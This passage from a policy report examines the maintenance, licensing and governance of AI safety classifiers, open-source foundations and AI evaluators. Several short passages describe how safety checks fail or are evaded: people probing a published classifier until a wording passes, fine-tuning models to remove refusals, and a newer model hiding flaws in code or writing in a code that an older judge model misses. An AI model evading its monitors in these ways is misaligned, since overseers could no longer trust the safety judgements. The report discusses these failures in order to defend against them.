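A central service also saves small users money. Suppose a machine that can run a good classifier costs a hypothetical $1 an hour. Running it all month costs about $720, whether a forum receives 50 posts a day or 50,000. A central service shares its machines among many customers and can let the smallest use it for free, as Jigsaw and OpenAI have done. Central improvements can also help smaller language communities, whose forums could rarely pay for such work themselves. OpenAI reported that its new moderation model did better in languages including Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian than the previous one had done in English.

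These advantages are strongest when the tool blocks harmful material, because customers then want the best current verdict. Anyone measuring change over time needs a version that stays the same. A vendor can serve both by offering a continually improved version alongside a dated, fixed one, as OpenAI does for moderation. Running old versions costs money, so the vendor will eventually retire them, but it can give customers enough notice to run both the old and new versions on their stored texts. It can also publish the date of every update without revealing what the new version detects, so that researchers know when to rescore their control sets and abusers learn very little.

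## Model weights as a safety dependency

A team that runs a classifier or judge model on its own machines isn't affected by the owner's shutdown dates. The team can run the model this way only if someone has published the weights, and the team may end up with a model that works for years but that none of its members can properly repair.

### Safety work that runs on published weights

Several large AI developers publish safety classifiers. These three are among the best known.

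| Classifier | Developer and release | Built on | Licence | Signs of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | OpenAI, October 2025 | gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | OpenAI later published teen-safety policies for it |
| Llama Guard 4 (text and images) | Meta, April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Community License | Hosting companies still offer it |
| ShieldGemma 2 (images) | Google, 2025 | Gemma 3 | Gemma Terms of Use | Google listed no newer version in August 2026 |

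Only the first shows clear signs of continued work. OpenAI released the teen-safety policies through ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open-source safety tools. OpenRouter (2025), which sells access to many companies' models, has listed Llama Guard 4 since 30 April 2025, so the model is at least 19 months old. For text, Google still offers ShieldGemma 1, built on the even older Gemma 2.

NVIDIA describes Llama Guard 4 as a model that reads a prompt or a reply, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories of harm it found. Classifiers of this kind usually learn from thousands of human-labelled examples. Their input never includes the rules that the labellers followed, so changing the rules requires new labels and more training.

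gpt-oss-safeguard works differently, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The user gives it a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving its verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the same afternoon without any training. In OpenAI's internal test, a verdict counted as correct only if it was right under several policies at once, and the model beat the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead.

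Despite this flexibility, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every post takes too much computing power for a large platform. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to pick out the content that needs a closer look.

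Judge models with open weights, like the three in *MedPsy*, can also run locally.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, depends on weights even more. A hosted service normally returns only the answer, so outside researchers need a copy of the model. Their tools also tend to work with only one model. Google's Gemma Scope, for instance, was trained on the internal signals of particular Gemma models and can't simply be attached to a newer one.

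Checking an earlier finding requires the same weights, even if a better model exists. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download process, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a "high-performance replacement". That advice suits someone building a chatbot, but a researcher repeating an experiment has to find another copy of the old model.

### Why weights are harder to repair than code

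Suppose drug dealers start using a new word for what they sell, and a classifier misses their posts. If the classifier were an ordinary program with a list of banned words, a programmer could add the new word, run the tests and publish the fix within an hour. But a model's knowledge of drug slang is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can look through them and correct the right ones.

There are four ways to update it, and each needs more than the last.

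| Method | What it needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word to the written policy | A classifier that reads a policy | Any user |
| Fine-tune the classifier | The weights, new labelled examples and a few powerful chips | A user with some expertise |
| Retrain the classifier from its base model | The original labelled examples and training code as well | Usually only the owner |
| Retrain the base model too | Its full training data and code, and a very large amount of computing power | The owner, if it kept everything |

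Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples. If an H100, a powerful AI chip, rents for $2.50 an hour, fine-tuning a classifier on eight of them for a day takes 192 chip-hours and costs $480. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $5.25 million at the same price, about 11,000 times as much. That estimate excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

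The team can afford to fine-tune the classifier but risks damaging it. Training on the new slang changes weights that the model also uses for other judgements, so it may get worse at, for example, recognising threats. Developers usually limit this by mixing in some of the original training examples, which outsiders seldom have. Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on selected images from the WebLI collection and artificial images from an internal system, according to its *ShieldGemma model card* (2025). Someone else could train a similar classifier on other images, but couldn't reproduce this one.

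Separate fine-tuning also makes flag rates less comparable, because 20 teams that each teach their copies the new slang will have 20 slightly different classifiers. A shared project could publish one agreed update, and fine-tuning makes that affordable for a classifier. But the project would still need to collect good examples every year, as the people who forked security scanners found with their tests.

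A written policy avoids much of this trouble if somebody has noticed the new word. But it can't give the model an ability it lacks, such as a good understanding of a language that barely appeared in its training data.

The software around the weights needs maintenance too. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model works correctly only with prompts in the harmony format. It fits on a single H100, so a small organisation can run it. Someone has to keep the programs that load the model and format its prompts working on new machines, but these are ordinary code that anyone can repair.

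### What the licences allow

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights is still bound by the terms they were released under. The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss-safeguard is the most generous of the three. It is perpetual and irrevocable, except that anyone who brings a patent suit over the work loses the patent rights it grants. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says that the company's usage policy for gpt-oss also applies.

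*A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, by the nonprofit ROOST, calls the model a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is broadly right for the version people already have, because anyone with a copy could lawfully republish it if OpenAI deleted the download page. For later versions, the only assurance is OpenAI's commitment to keep developing the models with ROOST's community.

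Google's *ShieldGemma model card* puts ShieldGemma 2 under the company's own terms for Gemma. These are the clauses in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed on 1 April 2026, that matter most to a safety team:

- **Permitted use.** Users must follow a separate list of prohibited uses and pass the same restrictions on to anyone who receives a copy from them.
- **Enforcement.** Google may restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise".
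- **Termination.** Google may end the agreement if the user breaks any of its terms. The user must then delete every copy of the model and of its "Model Derivatives".

Google can't end the agreement just because its business plans have changed, which is better protection than customers of a hosted service usually get. The agreement also has no clause that lets Google rewrite it for people who have already accepted it. But in a 2024 copy of its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, Google reserved the right to update the list of prohibited uses. A user could therefore face a dispute over whether a new prohibition covers a model they downloaded years earlier.

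"Model Derivatives" includes other models trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. A team that trained a substitute on ShieldGemma's outputs, in case it lost access to the model, might therefore have to delete the substitute too.

Meta's terms are stricter about who may use the model and for what. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaches it, and they must then delete the model. The user threshold will affect few safety teams, but three other restrictions could affect them.

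Meta doesn't license its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the European Union or people who live there. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so a safety company based in Paris apparently has no licence to run it, although the company may use a product that a firm outside the EU has built on the model.

Meta also prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and gives the example of an electric company managing a city's grid. If that company let another AI system help run the grid, it apparently couldn't use Llama Guard to check the system's commands. The use policy bans military and nuclear uses as well, so some of the places where a mistake would do the most harm can't use Llama Guard without special permission.

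Meta forbids users to deliberately remove a model's safety measures, but safety researchers sometimes do this to find out how dangerous a model could become. Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case, so it decides who may do this research on its models.

Terms can also become more generous. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows clause by clause what Meta changed between two versions released three months apart. Llama 3's licence barred people from using the model's output to improve other large language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Because each version has its own licence, the change gave no new rights to people who stayed on Llama 3.

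### The argument over training data

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) counts a model as open source only if its developer releases the training data and code along with the weights. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, written to secure the freedom to use, study, modify and share an AI system, is less strict. Version 1.0, from October 2024, requires the weights and the code under open terms. For the data, it requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but developers can withhold data they are unable to share.

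Critics argue that training data is to a model what source code is to a program, so a model released without its data isn't open source. Defenders reply that developers often can't lawfully publish the data, because it contains medical records or other people's copyrighted work, and that a rule requiring the data would leave very few models that qualify.

The defenders' case is unusually strong for safety classifiers. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries. Nobody could legally publish the training data for a classifier that detects them, so such a classifier could never be open source if a strict rule required publication. The critics are right, however, that users can't maintain a classifier as well without its training data. A description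 of the data may help a team build a similar classifier, but the team would need the data itself to mix into the next round of fine-tuning.

Most developers don't meet even the weaker standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the training data information the definition requires. The OSAI Index, which records how open AI models are, lists Llama 4 as having no data documentation and a licence that isn't an approved open one.

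### Companies that change course

The supply of new weights depends on a few companies' plans, which can change in either direction. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept those of its later language models private for years and then released gpt-oss in August 2025. Meta now lists its newer Muse models ahead of Llama on its developer site, where Llama 4 is still the latest Llama. In his lecture, Lambert names both Muse and Llama among Meta's open-weight families, so Meta hasn't stopped publishing weights, but this is only weak evidence that Llama Guard will get a successor.

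Governments could also cut off the supply of open weights. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. In the same six-week period, a major US laboratory resumed publishing weights.

Fully documented models offer some protection. Lambert lists four families whose developers publish the training data and code: OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin. OLMo comes from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland built Apertus and released its weights, data and training code. If the developers of these models stopped work, someone else could train the next version from the published materials, which nobody could do for Llama or Gemma.

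Open model projects such as Ai2's and Apertus need a lot of money and depend on a few sources for it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for open models led by Ai2, about half of it from Nvidia. Apertus relied on public institutions and public supercomputers. Publishing everything about a model lets a new steward take over, but that steward would still have to find a similar budget.

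A safety classifier could use one of these as its base model. If a project fine-tuned OLMo on examples it was allowed to share, others could rebuild the classifier from scratch. It would probably be weaker than one built on the best open-weight model, which may be acceptable for sorting forum posts but much less so for judging an AI agent's code.

### Whether an old classifier can assess a new model

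Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI developers may have had private models at those levels earlier, so the true gaps could be wider.

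Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that some open-weight models were trained on material resembling the public questions. Safety teams should probably expect the larger gap, because the behaviour they want a judge to recognise will often be new.

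Specialised safety models are further behind the frontier than these figures suggest, because their developers update them less often. gpt-oss-safeguard came out 13 months ago and is built on a base model from August 2025. A team with its own hardware can run a judge that is three months behind the frontier, but its ready-made classifier may be more than a year behind.

This matters less for some tasks. An old judge model can check a new model's answer against a known solution because it only has to compare the two, and an old classifier can usually recognise a plain insult whoever wrote it. Problems arise when the newer model does something the older one can't follow, such as hiding a flaw in a long program or writing in a code that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

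An outdated classifier can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose that a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those. It reports 190 harmful answers, or 1.9%. The company then switches to a stronger chatbot that gives just as many harmful answers but words them more subtly, and the classifier catches only 80%. It now reports 160, or 1.6%. The company's chart shows an improvement, while the number of missed answers has gone up from 10 to 40. (The example ignores false alarms.)

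Reading a random sample of the answers that passed would reveal this slowly, because only 40 of the 9,840 unflagged answers are harmful and a person who reads 500 would find about two. It is more efficient to have experts collect or write harmful answers in the new model's style and test the classifier on those before relying on it. If it misses too many, the team can fine-tune it on the rest of the collection, or use the old classifier as a first filter and a newer judge for the difficult cases.

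### The case against publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. If people find a dangerous use for a hosted model, its owner can block the requests or shut down the service, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Users can also fine-tune a published model to remove its refusals, so its developer has to consider what the model could do without safeguards.

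Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk in biology. This was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but it doesn't apply to stronger models.

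More recent open-weight models can do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but afterwards anyone can use the capability and no company can withdraw it.

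The objection is much weaker for classifiers. A small model that only labels text or images can't write an attack. Larger classifiers need more care. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard is a general language model that someone could fine-tune for other purposes. But anyone could already download gpt-oss itself and do the same, so releasing the classifier added little risk. The same reasoning applies to Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose base models were also public, but it wouldn't apply to a classifier built on a powerful model that its developer had kept private.

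Publishing a classifier helps people who want to evade it. They can try thousands of wordings on their own copy until one passes, and no owner will notice the attempts. If many websites use the same classifier, that wording may work on all of them. Websites can reduce this risk by writing their own policies, fine-tuning their copies or adding a second check that they keep secret.

OpenAI may have avoided part of the problem by not publishing the system it uses internally. It describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of an approach it developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. This is more careful than ROOST's description of it as a moderation model already used in major products. An attacker who defeats the published model hasn't necessarily defeated the internal one, but researchers also can't be sure how ChatGPT's own safeguards behave from examining the published model.

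### Shared custody without publication

Some classifiers are too sensitive to publish. Abusers with a private copy of a child-safety classifier, for example, could alter images until it no longer recognised them. In November 2026 OpenAI released such a classifier and made it free to organisations that apply and are approved. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says applicants must be able to review what the classifier flags and report it to the US clearing house for such material. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the accompanying test results as a rare step in a field that had relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers". Rodriguez's co-author Camille François is the founding president of ROOST, whose review tool Coop connects to the classifier, so this praise isn't fully independent.

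Vetted access keeps the classifier away from most abusers, but OpenAI still decides who may use it and for how long. Under shared custody, the owner would deposit a copy of the weights with an independent organisation, along with the software that runs them and the instructions given to human labellers. The custodian would keep the copy secret. If the owner closed the service or stopped supporting that version, the custodian could run the model for approved users and return only the scores.

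Such an agreement would have suited Perspective. Websites need answers within a fraction of a second, but researchers comparing old and new results could wait a day. If an old classifier fits on one chip rented at $2.50 an hour and researchers need it for 20 hours a month, the computing costs $50 a month. Staff and security would cost far more, though a custodian of many models could spread that expense across them.

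An agreement to deposit the weights with a custodian has to be in place before it is needed, because a company that is closing a service or selling itself has little reason to negotiate one. The deposit also creates a second place from which someone could steal the weights, a risk that is small for a comment classifier but serious for a frontier model. The deposited copy would still become outdated, and to update it the custodian would need the right to fine-tune it and, where the law allows, the training examples.

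## Foundations, nonprofits and governments as stewards

An independent steward protects users only if it can't behave like the vendor it replaced. Foundations, nonprofits and government bodies can also lock people out, change a tool's direction or run short of money. The risk depends on their rules on who owns the name, appoints the maintainers, votes, pays, can change the licence and hears appeals.

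These rules also distinguish vendor neutrality from community governance, which people easily confuse. A project is vendor-neutral if several companies share the decisions, so that none can change the terms alone. It is community-governed in the full sense only if users and other outsiders vote too. Users of a database often don't need a vote, because the companies in charge compete with one another. A vote matters more for a safety test, because AI developers might all prefer an easier test even if they compete on everything else.

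### What a seat costs at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools, data and applications. Anthropic created it and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched on 9 December 2025. By then, MCP's software development kits had more than 97 million monthly downloads, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). MCP is a useful precedent for safety tools, though it isn't one itself, because an AI developer gave away infrastructure that its competitors also use.

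The new foundation is a directed fund, meaning it has its own board and budget but sits under the Linux Foundation. Members' rights depend mainly on what they pay. The fees below, from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, apply to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Fee | Say on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
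| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for a shared seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No seat listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No seat and no vote |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). In January 2026 a Shopify executive joined the board to represent the Gold members, so Platinum members held eight of these nine seats. Each Platinum member also has one representative on the technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon, describes this structure in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The foundation had 190 members by May, according to *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (Linux Foundation, 2026), so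 about 4% of the members held those eight board seats.

The foundation is vendor-neutral, since Anthropic can't outvote the other seven Platinum members. But five of the eight (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) train advanced AI models. If the foundation adopted an evaluation harness under the same rules, these five would have a majority of the nine seats. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff use such a harness every day, could join for free but couldn't vote.

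The board decides on the budget, investments, new members and new projects, but each project controls its own technical direction. Outsiders can watch the technical committee's meetings, and members at every level can join the working groups, which Platinum and Gold members chair. Companies evidently find these terms acceptable, because 97 signed up as Gold or Silver members at the first opportunity. But joining doesn't guarantee much influence. In *A Stronger Voice*, published on the foundation's own site, Pineda (2026) wrote that the route from wanting to contribute to actually contributing had "stayed foggy" for members.

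### Who has the final say over MCP

The Model Context Protocol's governance rules reserve no seats for companies. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals and keep them if they change jobs. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and normally license it under Apache 2.0. The core maintainers can approve exceptions, but only for other open licences, so they couldn't move the official version to a source-available licence as HashiCorp did with Terraform.

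MCP's governance rules concentrate technical power in a few people. Maintainers look after particular areas, and core maintainers can overrule them by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Each change then needs approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP, and from two-thirds of the core maintainers.

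MCP has eight core maintainers, two of whom are lead maintainers. A rule change needs a two-thirds vote, or six of the eight, so the leads have to persuade at least four colleagues. If the other six all wanted to abolish the leads' veto, they couldn't put the proposal to a vote. The leads could also, in theory, replace core maintainers who opposed one of their proposals. The Linux Foundation's approval is therefore a more reliable safeguard than the two-thirds vote.

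Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) work at Anthropic. In the project's *Maintainer update* (2026), David Soria Parra announced that his colleague Den Delimarsky would join him as a lead maintainer and that Clare Liguori of Amazon would become a core maintainer. OpenAI's Nick Cooper is also a core maintainer. Anthropic has given up the power to change MCP's terms alone, but its employees still make the final decisions on technical questions, much as Buoyant's did at Linkerd.

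This arrangement can work well for a protocol. A small group with final authority avoids deadlock, and companies that dislike a new version can refuse to adopt it. It would suit a safety test less well. If a developer believed its model had failed a test because the harness's scorer was wrong, MCP's rules would let it take the dispute to the core maintainers and then to the leads, who are expected to explain their reasoning in public. But if the leads worked for a rival developer, there would be nobody else to appeal to, because the Linux Foundation has promised not to dictate technical direction.

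### Synadia's attempt to take back NATS

Giving a project to a foundation is supposed to be permanent. In 2018, Synadia gave NATS, software that passes messages between the parts of large computer systems, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), another part of the Linux Foundation. Synadia tried to take it back in 2025.

On 27 March 2025 a lawyer for Synadia demanded the return of the NATS project's domain name and code repository by 10 April. Synadia's chief executive, Derek Collison, made a formal proposal on 9 April. heise online's *Is a split imminent?* reports that Synadia had invested $30 million, by its own account, and wanted to move the NATS server to the Business Source License.

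Synadia complained that the foundation had failed to attract other contributors. It said its own staff still did 97% of the work, according to The Stack's *We want it back*. CNCF answered that more than 700 other organisations had contributed and it had spent over $90,000 on security audits. The 97% and 700 figures can both be right, since the 700 organisations could share the remaining 3% of the work. Synadia also said it had never considered relicensing the whole codebase, which is consistent with its proposal only because the server is one part of NATS.

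The Apache licence already allowed Synadia to build a closed product from the code under another name. But Synadia wanted the existing name, domain and repository, so the trademark became the main issue. According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), the foundation's charter requires every project to transfer its trademark to the Linux Foundation, and Synadia had promised in writing to do this. Major League Baseball then objected to the name because "Nats" is also short for the Washington Nationals. After that dispute ended, CNCF paid Synadia $10,000 towards its trademark costs, but Synadia never completed the transfer.

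Collison said Synadia had believed it had to hand over the trademark only once NATS graduated, CNCF's term for reaching full maturity. Runtime's *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute* points out that CNCF took about five years to realise it didn't own the name. Synadia's lawyer called the company's earlier commitment "too vague to be enforceable".

CNCF asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations and appealed for new maintainers. On 1 May, 35 days after the lawyer's letter, the two sides announced a settlement. Synadia agreed to assign its two trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, and CNCF kept the domain, the repositories and the Apache licence (CNCF, 2025). Synadia can still sell a closed version under a new name.

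CNCF negotiated from a strong position because it already controlled the domain and repositories. If Synadia had kept those as well, the foundation would have had only a disputed promise and code that anyone could copy. A developer that gives a harness to a foundation should complete the trademark transfer at the start, while both sides still agree. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that vendors don't always grasp that this step is irreversible. He defended CNCF's position but thought its model "clearly isn't right for everyone".

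Before the settlement, nobody knew who would maintain NATS if Synadia left. Synadia still does much of the work, and the settlement didn't add a second group of programmers. The foundation can't make a vendor stay, although it can keep the vendor from taking the project's name.

A foundation's own rules can change too. On 28 May 2025, CNCF's governing board amended its charter by email vote to set licence terms for specifications (CNCF, 2025). This was an ordinary legal change, but it shows that CNCF's users depend on its board as well as its charter. The charter gives outsiders some influence by letting project maintainers and companies that use the software choose part of the technical oversight committee. That makes CNCF more community-governed than the Agentic AI Foundation, although these users are member companies rather than individuals.

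### How Ruby Central took control of RubyGems

A nonprofit without corporate members can also act alone. Ruby Central, founded in 2001, runs RubyGems.org, where Ruby programmers get packages of ready-made code. They install these packages with two programs, RubyGems and Bundler, which long-time maintainers developed partly as volunteers and partly as Ruby Central contractors.

In August 2025, two of those maintainers, André Arko and Samuel Giddins, announced a new tool that could eventually replace RubyGems and Bundler. Giddins was leaving his job at Ruby Central, and Arko had already resigned as an adviser. Ruby Central wanted to end their access to the live service. But the same accounts on GitHub, the website that hosts the code, controlled access to both the service and the programs. Ruby Central's open source director, Marty Haught, had no administrative rights on GitHub.

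*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) is the most detailed account. Schneems, whose name is Richard Schneeman, joined Ruby Central's open source committee after the events, so he isn't independent of the organization. But he checked people's recollections against GitHub's access logs and listed mistakes by Ruby Central.

| Date in September 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | At Haught's request, another maintainer reduces the access of Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde and gives Haught administrative rights |
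| 14 | Emde proposes written governance rules, with a vote before anyone loses access |
| 16 | Ruby Central has the three maintainers' access restored |
| 17 | Four maintainers tell Haught that no Ruby Central employee should keep control of the GitHub account |
| 18 | The board votes to remove Arko and Giddins, and Haught cuts off four people, including Emde and Bundler's most active contributor, David Rodríguez |

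Haught had meant to reduce Emde's and Rodríguez's access rather than remove them completely. He apologised the same day, but Ruby Central lost six paid contributors, including Arko and Giddins. Haught had also called the proposed governance rules "a great start" that same day and promised to work on them.

The two sides disagreed about whether Ruby Central had the right to do this. Ruby Central had taken over the work of an earlier nonprofit, Ruby Together, in 2021. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, found nothing in the merger agreement that transferred control of RubyGems or Bundler. Ruby Central replied in its *Source of Truth Update* (2025) that it had managed both projects since the merger, as their introductory files stated, and was responsible for their security. It had a much stronger claim to the service than to the programs, because it had long helped pay for the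 service but had no comparable history of running the programs.

Ruby Central had good reason for concern. It did not have legal agreements with everyone who could access its live servers. In August, Arko had offered to provide free emergency cover in return for access logs that contained personal information, a proposal Ruby Central considered unethical. Arko has since said he has no interest in personal data. But Ruby Central overlooked an obvious risk. About two weeks after it locked him out of GitHub, Arko found he could still get into the service's Amazon account.

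Some maintainers believe a sponsor demanded Arko's removal. Shopify, which sells e-commerce software, had pledged $1 million over four years. One board member wrote publicly that Ruby Central had to impose controls by a deadline "or lose the funding that we use to keep those things online". Ruby Central says it set the deadline itself and that no sponsor directed the decision. Schneeman traced the plan to remove Arko back to at least 26 August, more than a week before the conference where the demand was supposedly made. A demand made there can't have started the plan, but worry about money could still have hurried the board.

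The dispute was between Ruby Central's board and the maintainers, two small groups that had each chosen their own members. The board picks its members from people who apply. It has never published its minutes, and nobody outside it could appeal. The maintainers were not offering users a vote either. At the meeting on 17 September, they argued that only people who already had administrative control should decide who else received it.

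On 17 October the Ruby core team, which develops the language, took over the two programs' repositories. Ruby Central kept the website and continued to help manage the programs. According to Socket, a security company, the former maintainers offered to transfer their claims to the Bundler name to Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, as part of a legal settlement. They have also worked on a competing package service, gem.coop.

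In 2026 Ruby Central acknowledged that it was in "real financial jeopardy" and parted with its executive director and chief financial officer. It invited contributors and other community members to join new steering committees, but board members lead them and the invitation doesn't mention binding votes.

A nonprofit that runs both a safety tool and a hosted service could avoid much of this conflict by keeping them separate. It needs the right to revoke a former employee's access to its servers within minutes. Removing someone as a maintainer of the open code is less urgent and could require a published reason, a vote and an appeal to people who took no part in the decision.

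### Nonprofits behind AI safety tools

Meridian Labs, which maintains Petri and helps develop Inspect, also hosts Scout, a tool for analysing records of AI agents. When Anthropic announced Petri's transfer, it didn't explain who appoints Meridian's board, who funds it or whether the rights to Petri's name had moved with the code. Petri's users should ask about all three, and about what would happen to the tools if Meridian closed.

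ROOST, which helps distribute open safety classifiers, is closer to a joint industry project. It started in February 2025 with more than $27 million from technology companies and philanthropic funders, and its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Having several backers makes ROOST less dependent on any one of them, but it still relies on OpenAI for the next version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

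Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and makes software for examining their behaviour, has published more about its funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees, and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers as organisations, and it had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026.

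Donations from OpenAI and Anthropic employees made up 38% of Transluce's revenue. This money is safer than a contract worth the same amount because no manager at either company can cancel an employee's donation. But these employees often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so they might have less to give if a damaging evaluation lowered the share price. Some might still welcome the evaluation, since people who donate to an outside evaluator presumably want their employer examined.

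The 38% may also leave out people with similar interests. Transluce counts someone as a developer employee only if they worked for the developer when they donated. A person who left Anthropic in March, kept their shares and donated in April would not appear in the figure.

Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put subjects off limits. It owns no shares in AI developers, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer if they or their spouse have a significant financial interest in that developer. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses any funding from the system's developer, the developer's close competitors or their employees.

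Transluce designed this policy to meet requirement 2.3 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations by outside organisations. The requirement obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. This helps readers judge an evaluator's independence, but it doesn't give the evaluator another source of income. An organisation that received 5% of its revenue from people at AI developers and one that received 80% could both publish such a policy, so readers also need to know the percentages.

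### Evaluators with friends at the companies

Evaluators may have conflicts of interest besides money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risks.

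Critics have singled out people at METR, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A former Anthropic employee has joined METR. METR says that it takes no funding from leading AI developers and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have built advanced models are well suited to testing them.

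METR's answer about the dates is a good defence against the claim that a current board member's spouse ran the investigation, but it matters less for future work. If METR examines OpenAI again, it should assign someone else or explain why it hasn't. Transluce's automatic ban covers a spouse's financial interest but doesn't expressly mention an unpaid board seat, although its staff must also report other potential conflicts.

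The two criticisms also imply opposite errors. An evaluator with friends at a company may be too lenient towards it, while one who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may be too severe. Outsiders can't tell from a list of acquaintances which way an evaluator is biased, if at all. They can learn more by giving the same records to evaluators from another background, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, and comparing their conclusions. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients, so it may have its own conflicts of interest.

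### Three governments, three arrangements

Governments can pay evaluators without relying on AI developers or their employees. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its remit and budget and answer to Parliament for both. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus towards national security and crime, without a vote by the users of Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework.

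A minister could stop paying for new versions of Inspect but couldn't withdraw the old ones, which are under an open licence. The institute's private tests and its arrangements with AI developers are more vulnerable to a minister's decision, because no licence lets an outside group continue them.

Singapore combines government ownership with company membership. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 as a nonprofit subsidiary. The foundation publishes open-source testing tools, including Project Moonshot, which tests language models. At the launch, the agency and six companies (Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Singapore's Aicadium) became premier members, who were to guide the foundation's direction. More than 60 other organisations joined as general members, without that role.

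This arrangement gives AI Verify industry expertise and a government owner that can outlast any one company's interest in the project. It also lets Google and Microsoft, which build AI models, help guide the tests. The foundation is closer to vendor-neutral than to community-governed, and the government can reorganise it because it is a government subsidiary.

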